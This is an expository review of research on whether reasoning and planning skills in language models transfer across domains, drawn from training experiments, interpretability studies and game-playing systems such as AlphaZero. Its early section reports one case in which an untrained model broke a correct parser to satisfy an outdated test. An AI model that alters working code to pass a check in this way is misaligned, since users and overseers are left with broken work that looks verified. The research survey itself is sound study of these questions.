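Researchers trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and planning schedules. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. On 40 office tasks held back from training, the model's success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. Its success rate also rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects, although none of the training tasks involved software engineering.

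After training, the model also ran formal tests of its code in 73.3% of the programming tasks, up from 37.5%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. In one task, the original model wrote a correct parser, then broke it to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model identified the conflict between the test and the request and left the parser alone. In an office task, the original model noted that a student could take only second-year courses, then failed to apply this limit while fixing an overcrowded semester. The trained model did not make this mistake. The training seems to have improved the same ability in both programming and office work.

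Ritchie and colleagues compared such pairs for all 77 programming tasks that the model solved only after training. The 5.8-point rise across the test's 731 tasks is a net gain of about 42 tasks, so the model must also have failed about 35 that it had solved before. The gain is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of tasks.

The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so has an interest in showing that such data has wide benefits. They call the link between long tasks and the gain in programming a hypothesis. They trained one model once and did not compare training on the office tasks with training on short tasks or on the same amount of programming data. Before the reinforcement learning, the model was also trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another company's model. Nobody measured how much of the gain came from that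 step. It could have passed on Kimi K2.6's working habits, and Kimi K2.6 may have had a lot of programming practice.

### The same training data with opposite effects

Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models on mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. The models were the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family. Both improved in mathematics. On 8 of the 14 tests in other subjects, one model improved while the other got worse, although a few of these changes were under a point. This suggests that the training did not simply improve reasoning, which should help any capable model.

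| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Questions about planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Making plans (BoxNet) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The most relevant test is BoxNet, which was not one of the 14, because the model has to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. Mathematics training more than doubled Qwen's first-try success rate, but Qwen still failed nine times out of ten. The same training made Gemma slightly worse at the task.

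Both models solved more problems after training when they were allowed many tries instead of one. The researchers let each model attempt each of 100 BoxNet problems 1,024 times. Qwen solved 34 of the problems at least once before training and 51 afterwards. Gemma went from 16 to 30, even though its average success rate had fallen. On one problem, the original Gemma model failed all 1,024 times and the trained one succeeded 749 times. A sample plan from before the training delivered one of the three boxes, while one from afterwards delivered all three and included a detour that the problem required. Training therefore made Gemma a more useful planner for someone who can easily generate and check a thousand plans per problem.

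The losses were just as specific. When a task required a single call to a software tool, the trained Qwen model sometimes made the right call and then spoiled it by generating a made-up reply and calling the tool again. After training on mathematics and programming together, Qwen failed all 1,024 attempts at a programming problem that the original model had solved 375 times. The original sorted the numbers first, which is fast, while every program the trained model wrote was too slow. But on another problem, the trained model succeeded 74 times and the original never did.

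In these programming examples, a way of solving the problem seems to have become either more common or less common. To check this more widely, Cheng and colleagues had Qwen answer each of 240 questions 16 times before mathematics training and 16 times after, and used another language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the earlier answers to that question, but the original model may have used those strategies too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

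### How favouring a strategy produces both transfer and forgetting

In Cheng and colleagues' simplified mathematical model of this process, a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training changes how likely it is to pick each strategy, and the change spreads to a new problem to the extent that the language model represents that problem similarly to the ones it trained on.

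The overlap between a new problem x′ and a training problem xᵢ measures this likeness. If φ(x) is the list of numbers that represents problem x inside the model, the overlap is

c(x′, xᵢ) = φ(x′)·φ(xᵢ) / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

It is 1 for identical representations and 0 for unrelated ones. To find which strategies training favours on the new problem, take each strategy and add up the overlaps of all the training problems it can solve. The strategies with the highest total form the favoured set, S. Let M be the set of strategies that actually work on the new problem. The theorem says that, after long reinforcement learning with only a very weak pull back towards the original model, the chance of picking a strategy that works is

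P(working strategy after training) = P₀(S and M) / P₀(S)

where P₀ means the probability before training. In other words, the model drops every strategy outside S and keeps its old preferences among the rest.

Suppose a model has three strategies: working backwards from the goal, searching through the possibilities, and answering from memory. In its mathematics training, the first two always work and memory never does. The model then meets two new problems that each overlap somewhat with the training problems. One is to schedule a bakery's ovens, which we assume requires working backwards. The other is to say which of two magazines is older, which requires memory.

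| Strategy | Bakery, before | Bakery, after | Magazines, before | Magazines, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work backwards | 10% | 25% | 10% | 33% |
| Search | 30% | 75% | 20% | 67% |
| Answer from memory | 60% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

For the bakery, S contains working backwards and searching, which started with a combined probability of 40%. Working backwards had 10 of those 40 points, so its probability rises from 10% to 10/40, or 25%. The model is now two and a half times as likely to plan the baking correctly, although it learned nothing about bakeries and no new way of planning. On the magazine question, the probability of picking the right strategy has fallen from 70% to zero, so the model no longer tries to remember the answer, even though it may still know it.

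Real training stops before this limit. To find the probabilities on a new problem at any earlier point, the model multiplies each strategy's starting probability by the factor by which its probability has changed on each training problem, raised to the power of that problem's overlap with the new one. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose that training on a single mathematics problem has so far doubled the probability of the two useful strategies there and cut the probability of memory to a third, and that the problem's overlap with the bakery is 0.5. On the bakery problem, the starting probabilities of the useful strategies are then multiplied by √2 and that of memory is divided by √3. After rescaling, the probability of working backwards rises from 10% to about 15.5%. It would have stayed at 10% with an overlap of zero, and with any positive overlap it would eventually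 reach 25%.

In this mathematical model, imitation differs from reinforcement learning by favouring only the strategies that the teacher used. If the teacher solved every mathematics problem by searching, the student always searches and its chance of success with the bakery drops to zero, but the chance rises to 100% if the teacher always worked backwards. Imitation can therefore produce better or much worse transfer than reinforcement learning, depending on the teacher. This fits what happened when Cheng and colleagues had both models imitate solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, while Qwen got worse on ten and improved on four.

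The theorem explains well how one round of training can both help and harm, but developers can't yet use it to predict what training will do. Nobody measured the overlaps in the real models, and without those measurements almost any pattern of gains and losses would fit. To measure them, researchers would have to examine whether a model represents and reasons about different domains in the same way. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it describes a model that already has some planning ability, not how a system might acquire it.

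### What makes the difference

The choice between imitation and reinforcement is the best-tested explanation. Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues each used one set of mathematics problems for both methods, and in both studies imitation damaged programming and instruction-following skills more than reinforcement did. These comparisons are imperfect, however. In Cheng and colleagues' study, for example, the step size for imitation was fifty times that for reinforcement, which could have caused some of the forgetting.

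Some of the forgetting may not be a loss of ability. After imitation training, both Qwen and Gemma scored 0% on a test of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%, so they must have stopped giving answers that the marking program could accept. As with the suppressed abilities in the previous section, a little further training might restore the scores, but neither group reports trying it.

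The training method matters less for planning than one might expect. Imitation did slightly better than reinforcement learning in Huan and colleagues' planning test. In Cheng and colleagues' version, Qwen scored 61.8% after imitation and 66.1% after reinforcement learning, both higher than the original model. Reinforcement learning did not help the small planner that failed on Rover and Briefcase.

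The starting model also matters, since Cheng and colleagues got opposite results when they changed the model but kept the mathematics problems the same. Their comparison doesn't show which feature of the model was responsible, because Qwen and Gemma had different pretraining and only the Gemma model had already been through instruction training. The effect of size is also unclear. The complete failure came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters and the gain in software engineering from one with 122 billion, but those experiments also differed in their tasks, methods and tests. None of these studies isolates the breadth of the model's earlier training.

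This doesn't settle whether planning is a single faculty. Thane Ruthenis, who thinks a system either has the general planner or lacks it, could say that the small model lacked it and the large one already had it. Someone who thinks competence is a collection of skills could point out that training on mathematics helped with some tasks and hurt others, which is odd if planning is a single faculty.

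In several small comparisons, training on a wider variety of tasks helped a little. Liu and colleagues raised the average score by about one point by training on three games instead of one. Shlomi and colleagues trained on eight planning domains instead of one, and success in a new domain rose from 6.6% to 9.2%. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training, the model's score on questions about planning rose from 66.1% to 72.1%, but it became slightly worse at calling tools and following instructions. Ten domains were evidently too few for the small planner, and nobody in these studies tried a hundred.

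Ritchie and colleagues favour task length as the explanation, but it has the least experimental support. They did not vary task length themselves, and instead cite a study by Liu and others (2026) of agents in four environments, in which training with longer sequences of actions was associated with better performance elsewhere. But according to Ritchie and colleagues' summary, that study experimentally changed only how much information the agents could observe, so the link with length is a correlation. The gains from mathematics and tic-tac-toe also show that some kinds of transfer do not require long tasks.

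The models that learned from mathematics or games could also write out their reasoning before answering, while the small planner had to produce its plan at once. Written reasoning lets a model list its goals, note the current state and detect mistakes in any subject. None of these studies isolates its effect on planning in a new domain, but researchers could easily do so by training two copies of a model on the same ten domains, letting only one reason in writing, and testing both on Rover and Briefcase.

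Even the 0% result is not good evidence of success for a developer who wants a planner that works only in its own domain. Belcamino and colleagues wanted their planner to generalise, so they had no reason to look for hidden ability, and they did not briefly train it in other new domains. The imaginary planner A in the previous section also looked confined to freight until it had a little training on bakery and theatre problems.

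## Whether a language model reasons with the same internal parts in every domain

Training on mathematics improved one model's programming, and training on office work improved another's software engineering, but test scores can't show what carried over. A model might plan deliveries and meals with the same parts, or with separate parts that both happened to improve. A developer who wants a model that can plan freight and nothing else could in principle remove the parts that plan meals if they are separate, but if the parts are shared, removing them would ruin the freight planning too.

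### What two domains could share

Most language models are transformers. For each token in a text, a transformer keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token's list separately. Each of the block's thousands of neurons computes one number from the list, then adds its own fixed pattern, scaled by that number, back to the list.

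One can picture a list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of those activations. Researchers call a direction a feature if it corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as "Texas" or "the opposite of", as some do. A circuit is a set of heads, neurons or features that together carry out a task.

A model could represent "this step has failed" with the same direction in chemistry and in freight. It could also use the same circuit in both domains to find another way forward. Sharing the direction doesn't guarantee sharing the circuit, because different circuits can respond to the same direction.

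Similar behaviour isn't enough to show either kind of sharing. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) identified recurring behaviours in 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, on tasks from diverse categories. These behaviours included rephrasing the task, drawing conclusions, bringing in outside knowledge and testing an idea on an example. Models do these things in every subject, but a model could have learned each behaviour separately for different subjects.

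### Being active and doing the work

A part may be active whenever a model reasons and still contribute nothing to the reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features that best separated written reasoning from ordinary web text. They then took web text that contained no reasoning and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature.

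Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted words. The researchers tested 248 of the others by having a language model write counterexamples, both ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. None passed as a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down". The test was strict and would miss reasoning spread across many features. But it gives good reason to be suspicious of a reported feature that is active in both physics and law, since the feature may only be detecting the word "therefore".

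To find out what a part does, researchers have to change it. In steering, they add a direction to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α is the strength. Researchers often compute v by subtracting the average activations on examples without some behaviour from the average on examples with it. Suppose a researcher finds a direction for "go back and try something else" in freight problems. If adding it to the activations also makes the model go back in bakery problems, the direction can cause the same behaviour in both domains.

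Ablation tests whether a model needs a part. The researcher switches the part off, or replaces its activity with its activity from another prompt, and sees which tasks the model now fails. If bakery plans fail along with freight plans, both depend on that part.

Either test can mislead. Steering may make a model write "Wait" more often without improving its answers. Ablating a large enough piece of a network damages its performance in every domain, so researchers need to compare the damage with the damage from ablating a random piece of the same size.

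Testing every neuron one at a time would take too long, so researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching. They run the model on two versions of a problem, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and calculate for each neuron:

importance = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the model's preference for the right answer would grow if the neuron's activity rose. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change in the problem and that response affects the answer.

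### Operations that models reuse

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest examples of reuse. It stud­ies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. The team trained 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLP neurons, used them to form hypotheses about how the model reached an output, and tested the hypotheses by intervening in the original model.

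Claude uses one feature both to add 36 and 59 and to work out the year in a journal citation. The feature responds to the combination of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. It is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model changed the year from 1995 to 1998. The original feature is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45.

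But something else in the model has to recognise that a citation calls for addition and decide which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave that part to future work. It is the more interesting part for anyone worried about planning, because planning has more to do with choosing operations than with carrying them out.

The researchers found similar reuse across languages. When the model completed a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the groups they had labelled multilingual were active in all three. They then replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt. The model produced a synonym in the right language each time, though the researchers had to set the features to six times their normal strength. Because the prompts differed only in language, the results show that the operation is independent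 of language but don't show whether it is also independent of subject.

The same study found that the model plans its rhymes when writing verse. As it completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

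This is planning in a meaningful sense, because a distant goal shapes the words that lead to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and they did not test whether the model uses the same machinery to plan towards goals in chess or freight. Their method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from these successes, so the examples prove that reuse happens but can't show how common it is.

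*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many attention heads serve several steps of a deduction, such as choosing a premise and choosing a rule. The researchers gave a Llama model with 1,024 heads a corrupted problem, then restored the activity of only 30 heads for each kind of decision. This recovered nearly all of the model's lost preference for the right premise or rule, and 60–85% of its lost preference for stopping at the right point. The result held for three ways of laying out the problem, but all the problems were deductions.

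Steering offers a more direct test across subjects. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes a steering vector fitted on mathematics that also helped with logic questions and programming. In four small models, it raised the share of programming problems solved at least once in eight attempts by between 1.5 and 3 percentage points, for example from 30.5% to 33.5%. The gain is consistent with a shared way of reasoning, but it is small enough that it could come from something else, such as answers that vary more from one attempt to the next.

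### Reasoning skills that were there before reasoning training

A developer who fine-tunes a general model also has to worry about what it learned in pretraining. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine thinking models, which write out long chains of reasoning, with the base models they were built from. They sorted the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back a step. For each kind, they searched for a steering vector that would make the base model produce it.

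They combined each pair of models into a hybrid. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the thinking model would have chosen a different next token, the thinking model's activations determined which vector to add. If the vectors drew out reasoning that the base model could already do, the hybrid should score nearly as well as the thinking model.

The hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores when the thinking model had been trained with reinforcement learning. With the largest of these models, the base model scored 69.5% on school arithmetic problems, the hybrid 95.5%, and the thinking model 97.2%. The researchers steered only about 12% of the tokens. When they replaced the vectors with random vectors of the same length, the hybrid did worse than the base model, so the particular directions mattered.

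When the thinking model had learned by imitating another model, the hybrid closed only 11% of the gap. This agrees with the previous section's mathematical model, in which reinforcement learning favours strategies the model already has and imitation favours the teacher's. The result could also mean that the search for vectors worked less well for imitation-trained models, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

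The title of their study slightly overstates what the experiment showed. Knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach is a large part of reasoning well, and the hybrid got that from the thinking model. When the researchers added vectors at random positions instead, the smaller of two hybrids did worse than its base model and the larger one closed only 28% of the gap. The researchers showed that the skills existed before reasoning training, but they tested only mathematics, so they did not show that the model uses the same parts in other subjects.

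In a related experiment, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a representation that two models share but use differently. It is a direction for backtracking, calculated from a base model's activations. Adding it to a reasoning model made that model backtrack about as reliably as adding a direction calculated from the reasoning model itself. Adding either direction to the base model did not make it backtrack. The paper suggests that the direction represents some more abstract concept, which only the reasoning model uses as a reason to backtrack. Likewise, finding the same direction in two domains would not show that a model uses it the same way in both.

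### Parts that serve one kind of task

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models do simple arithmetic with what they call a bag of heuristics, even though arithmetic is the skill where a single reusable method would be most expected. When Llama 3 8B completes "226 − 68 =", one neuron favours every answer from 150 to 180, because the result lies in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers. No single neuron finds the answer, but their small contributions add up to favour 158.

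About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the arithmetic correctly, and 91% of the most important ones matched a simple rule that the researchers could state. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations were unique to that operation, so the model does not seem to use one general method for all four.

This is compatible with the Anthropic results. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also a narrow rule, yet the model uses it in sums, citations and tables. A rule can be specific to one operation and still work in every subject that needs that operation, so leaving one subject out of training would not remove the rule.

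Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of neurons. On average, a task shared 12.9% of these neurons with another task in the same domain and 3.0% with a task in a different domain.

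They then ablated the neurons for one task and tested the models on the others. These are the average losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning could be due to chance, but the others probably aren't. Han and colleagues also checked whether the groups only reflected vocabulary, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. In GPT-2, an old model that can use these words but can't do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another.

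The results look less encouraging for a developer who wants a narrow system because formal reasoning is a broad category. It includes arithmetic, logic and Python code, and tasks of these different types shared many more neurons with one another than with physical or social tasks. This is evidence of sharing between domains in the everyday sense of the word, and it fits the finding that training on mathematics can improve programming.

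Removing a domain would also require ablating more than the top 0.1% of neurons. In their main experiment, Han and colleagues gave these neurons the values they would have had for a problem with a different answer, which pushes the model towards a mistake. When they instead set the formal-reasoning neurons to zero in one Qwen model, accuracy on other formal tasks fell by only 6.2 points, compared with 32.9 with misleading values. Ablating more neurons did more damage but was less selective. With misleading values in the top 5%, the same model lost 43 points within a domain and almost 17 in other domains.

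None of the tasks required a long plan either. The models answered short questions, such as whether a rubber duck floats or how someone feels after losing a competition, and the researchers measured importance only at the last token before the answer. They could have missed a planner that tracked goals over hundreds of tokens.

Whether parts look shared also depends on how finely a researcher divides the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, unrelated tasks used mostly the same ones. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. When the parts were individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

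Li and Subramani argue that tasks can share components without sharing an algorithm. In one Llama model, all six circuits had 17 components in common, and 14 of them were entire MLP blocks. A block has thousands of neurons, so it can serve two tasks that have nothing else in common. The tasks can therefore appear to share an algorithm if one compares whole blocks, but not if one compares neurons. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which is not a reasoning skill.

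The neuron circuits have a different drawback, which is that only about 4% of the important neurons in a typical example recurred in at least half of the examples of the same task. A developer who deleted the recurring neurons would therefore leave most of what the model uses on any particular problem. The choice of method also affects which heads and blocks are identified. For the same task, two methods produced sets that overlapped by only 23%, less than the overlap one of the methods found between two different tasks.

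Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) make the boldest claim of separation in *Thinking in Different Spaces*. For 20 pairs of models, they fitted linear formulas that predict one model's activations from the other's. Formulas fitted on either general-knowledge questions or arithmetic word problems worked fairly well on other questions of the same kind, but did much worse than guessing the average activation when applied to the other kind. They conclude that the two kinds of reasoning occupy separate regions of activation space.

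That conclusion is too strong. They fitted the formula on 70% of 817 general-knowledge questions, while the largest model's activations were lists of 8,192 numbers. With so few examples and so many adjustable quantities, a formula can easily fail on a new kind of text even if the model reasons about both kinds in the same way. They also did not ablate a part in one domain to see what happened in the other. They did find that the model easiest to correct with translated activations on general knowledge was the hardest to correct on arithmetic, so successful steering in one subject does not guarantee success in another.

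### Why even a separate skill is hard to cut out

Even if freight planning and meal planning use different features, a developer might not be able to remove just one of them by deleting neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and a single feature usually involves many neurons.

One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. The smallest example has two neurons and three features:

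| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Freight | 1 | 0 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cookery | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only one feature is active at a time, the two numbers are enough to determine which one. But a developer can't remove chemistry alone by deleting either neuron. Deleting neuron 1 erases freight, and deleting neuron 2 leaves chemistry and cookery with the same value, −0.5, so the network can't distinguish them.

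The developer could instead remove the chemistry direction from the activations:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here v is the chemistry direction, with length 1, and h·v measures how much of it the activations contain. The operation removes chemistry completely, but it also weakens freight and cookery by a quarter each, because their directions overlap with chemistry's. Real models have more dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so removing one would barely affect the other. This small overlap also lets a model represent far more features than it has dimensions, provided that few are active at once.

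Features may also spread over many neurons because training doesn't favor concentrating them in a few. If a feature is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, deleting ten of them leaves 99% of its strength. When Armstrong and colleagues forced their formulas to rely on only a few of one model's activations, the formulas explained about 1% of the variation in the other model's activations, down from 34%, which suggests this kind of spreading.

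In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) showed the problem in networks small enough to examine completely. They trained each network on two artificial puzzles that depended on different inputs, so the network didn't need one puzzle's solution to solve the other. The two solutions still often used the same neurons. After the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving the network's ability to solve the first puzzle, a little retraining often restored some ability at the second. The amount of overlap varied with the random numbers from which training started, so the solutions could be easier to separate in one network than in another trained on the same data.

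Deleting the neurons behind one skill would also damage another if the two skills were in superposition or shared a planner. If the skills only occupy the same neurons, better tools for finding directions, or training that keeps the skills apart, could separate them. But if both depend on the same planning computation, a developer couldn't remove one without the other, even with a perfect map of the network.

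### Many circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues give two possible explanations for why today's models are general. One is that a model has learned many different circuits, each for a particular task. A developer could then, in principle, transfer the relevant circuits to a smaller model and get a specialist as strong as the original. The other is that intelligence comes from a single algorithm, in which case it may be hard to build a narrow system as strong as a general one.

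If the many-circuits hypothesis is true, a freight-planning specialist could be much smaller than the general model and plan freight just as well. Ablating the parts of the general model that plan freight would leave its ability to plan meals intact, and vice versa. Once a developer had separated the two sets of parts, recovery training would not bring out any hidden skill at other kinds of planning in the specialist.

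Under the one-algorithm hypothesis, the developer could still remove facts about chemistry or virology, which might save some space. But the specialist would need the whole planner to do its own job, so any change that stopped it from planning the invented glassworks would also make it worse at freight.

The use of the same addition feature in a bibliography and a sum is evidence against a separate circuit for every task, while the separation between formal, physical and social reasoning is evidence against a single algorithm for all reasoning. Models seem to have a stock of operations, many of which they use in several subjects but few in all of them. If so, how hard it is to build a narrow system depends on which subjects have to be separated. Separating mathematics from judgements about people's feelings looks more feasible than separating mathematics from programming.

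Planning could still be an exception. A model might have many specialised operations and one general mechanism that chooses among them, which would be close to the planner that Thane Ruthenis describes. The experiments with hybrid models make this worth taking seriously, because the models' scores depended so much on choosing when to use each kind of reasoning. However, those experiments involved only mathematics.

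Researchers could test this directly by ablating the parts that a model needs to notice a breakdown in a freight network and find another route. They would then give the model the sixteen-step glassworks tasks, in which machines also break down. For comparison, they would repeat the test after ablating a random set of the same size instead. If the model could still repair its plans in the glassworks but not in freight, it would be using at least partly separate parts to plan in the two domains. If it lost both abilities, even careful ablation would not give the developer a planner that works only for freight.

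## Training a system from scratch on one domain

The most direct way to keep unwanted abilities out of a network is to never train it on data that could teach them. The developer starts with random parameters and trains only on data from one domain, so there is nothing to remove later and no planning skill left over from pretraining. This approach has produced superhuman game-playing systems that look many moves ahead but can do nothing outside their game. It has worked much less well for tasks that involve language.

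### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with a search procedure written by people. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search explores possible continuations and uses the network to choose which ones to examine further.

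Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the estimate to the running average of every move that led there. After 800 simulations, the program is most likely to play the moves that the search tried most often.

To pick the next move to try, the search gives each one a score. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, use a formula that comes very close to this one when the number of simulations is small:

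score(a) = Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves. Suppose the search has tried move A 80 times and move B 20 times. Their average values are 0.60 and 0.50, and their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. A scores 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69, and B scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74. The search tries B next, despite its lower average value, because it has tried B much less often than A.

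The formula does not refer to chess, so the same search could plan deliveries if it had a way to determine which actions were available, what each would lead to and how good the result would be.

In training, AlphaZero plays both sides of a game and then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

Training adjusts AlphaZero's network so that its prediction v moves closer to the game's result z, and its probability p(a) for each move a moves closer to the probability π(a) from the search. It also slightly penalizes large parameters. The network therefore learns to predict what the search would find, and better predictions improve the next search. After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a champion chess program. It lost none of the 100 games in a match between them, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with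 Stockfish's 70 million.

### What confines it to one game

Silver and colleagues used the same method for all three games but trained a separate network for each. Plaat notes in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026, preface dated 2020) that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

The chess network's input and output formats alone would prevent it from playing Go. It takes as input an 8 × 8 board with six kinds of piece on each side, while the Go network takes a 19 × 19 grid of stones. A chess move goes from one square to another, so the chess network has no output for placing a stone. It also has no input for text, such as a virology textbook.

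AlphaZero also depends on the rules of its game. Its search uses them to list the legal moves, work out the position after each move and recognise the end of the game. DeepMind's later program MuZero (Schrittwieser et al.) learns substitutes for these rules. It turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, and a network predicts how each action would change the list and how many points the action would earn. The search then uses these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a record for average performance on 57 Atari video games.

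MuZero's method is more general than AlphaZero's, but its trained networks are just as narrow. For example, a network trained to predict what happens in Go can't be used for planning in any other domain.

### Giving different games the same format

Chess and Go networks have different input and output formats, which makes it hard to tell whether a chess network has no competence at Go or has some that its format prevents it from using. Soemers, Mella and colleagues largely removed this obstacle in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021). They matched up the inputs and outputs of different games using Ludii, a system that describes more than 500 board games in a common language. For example, an input meaning "the first player has a piece here" could keep that meaning across games. They also used a type of network that can handle boards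 of any size.

One study trained each network on one game for 20 hours in the style of AlphaZero, then had it play a different game against a network trained on that game. In most pairings of distinct games, the network new to the game won close to 0% of the time. The main exception was a network trained on Minishogi, a small version of shogi, which won 97% of its games of full shogi. Networks also often did well when moved to a larger board, sometimes beating networks trained on it. Games on small boards are quicker, so the small-board networks had completed more training in their 20 hours.

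A network that loses to a specialist may still have some ability, since a weak player would lose too. Soemers and colleagues also gave each transferred network another 20 hours of training on the new game, then matched it against a network that had trained for 20 hours on the new game alone. This resembles the recovery test with an untrained control described earlier. In games about completing a line of pieces, the earlier training often helped. When networks moved from Diagonal Hex to ordinary Hex, which counts different connections between pieces, many of them did much worse than the control even after the extra training. Experience of one game can therefore be a handicap in another. The test could have missed an early lead that disappeared before the 20 hours ended.

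Chess variants show more precisely what carries over. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on more than 500 million positions from ordinary chess, each labelled with a move chosen by the chess engine Stockfish. The network, which used no search, then played ordinary chess and two variants on the website Lichess. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them.

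| Game | Legal moves | Share of Lichess players with a lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.9% | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 42.9% |
| Horde | 96.0% | 8.4% |

The network almost always made legal moves in Horde but played badly. Its good result in Chess960 may be partly because its human opponents rely on memorised openings, which don't help when the pieces start in different places. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, which search for their moves, the network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960.

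In Horde, it won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White against a version of Stockfish adapted for variants. Mészáros and colleagues see the result for Black as a sign that it learned to value captures. Capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too, so the result is weak evidence that it adapted to a new goal.

### A planner that a network learned for itself

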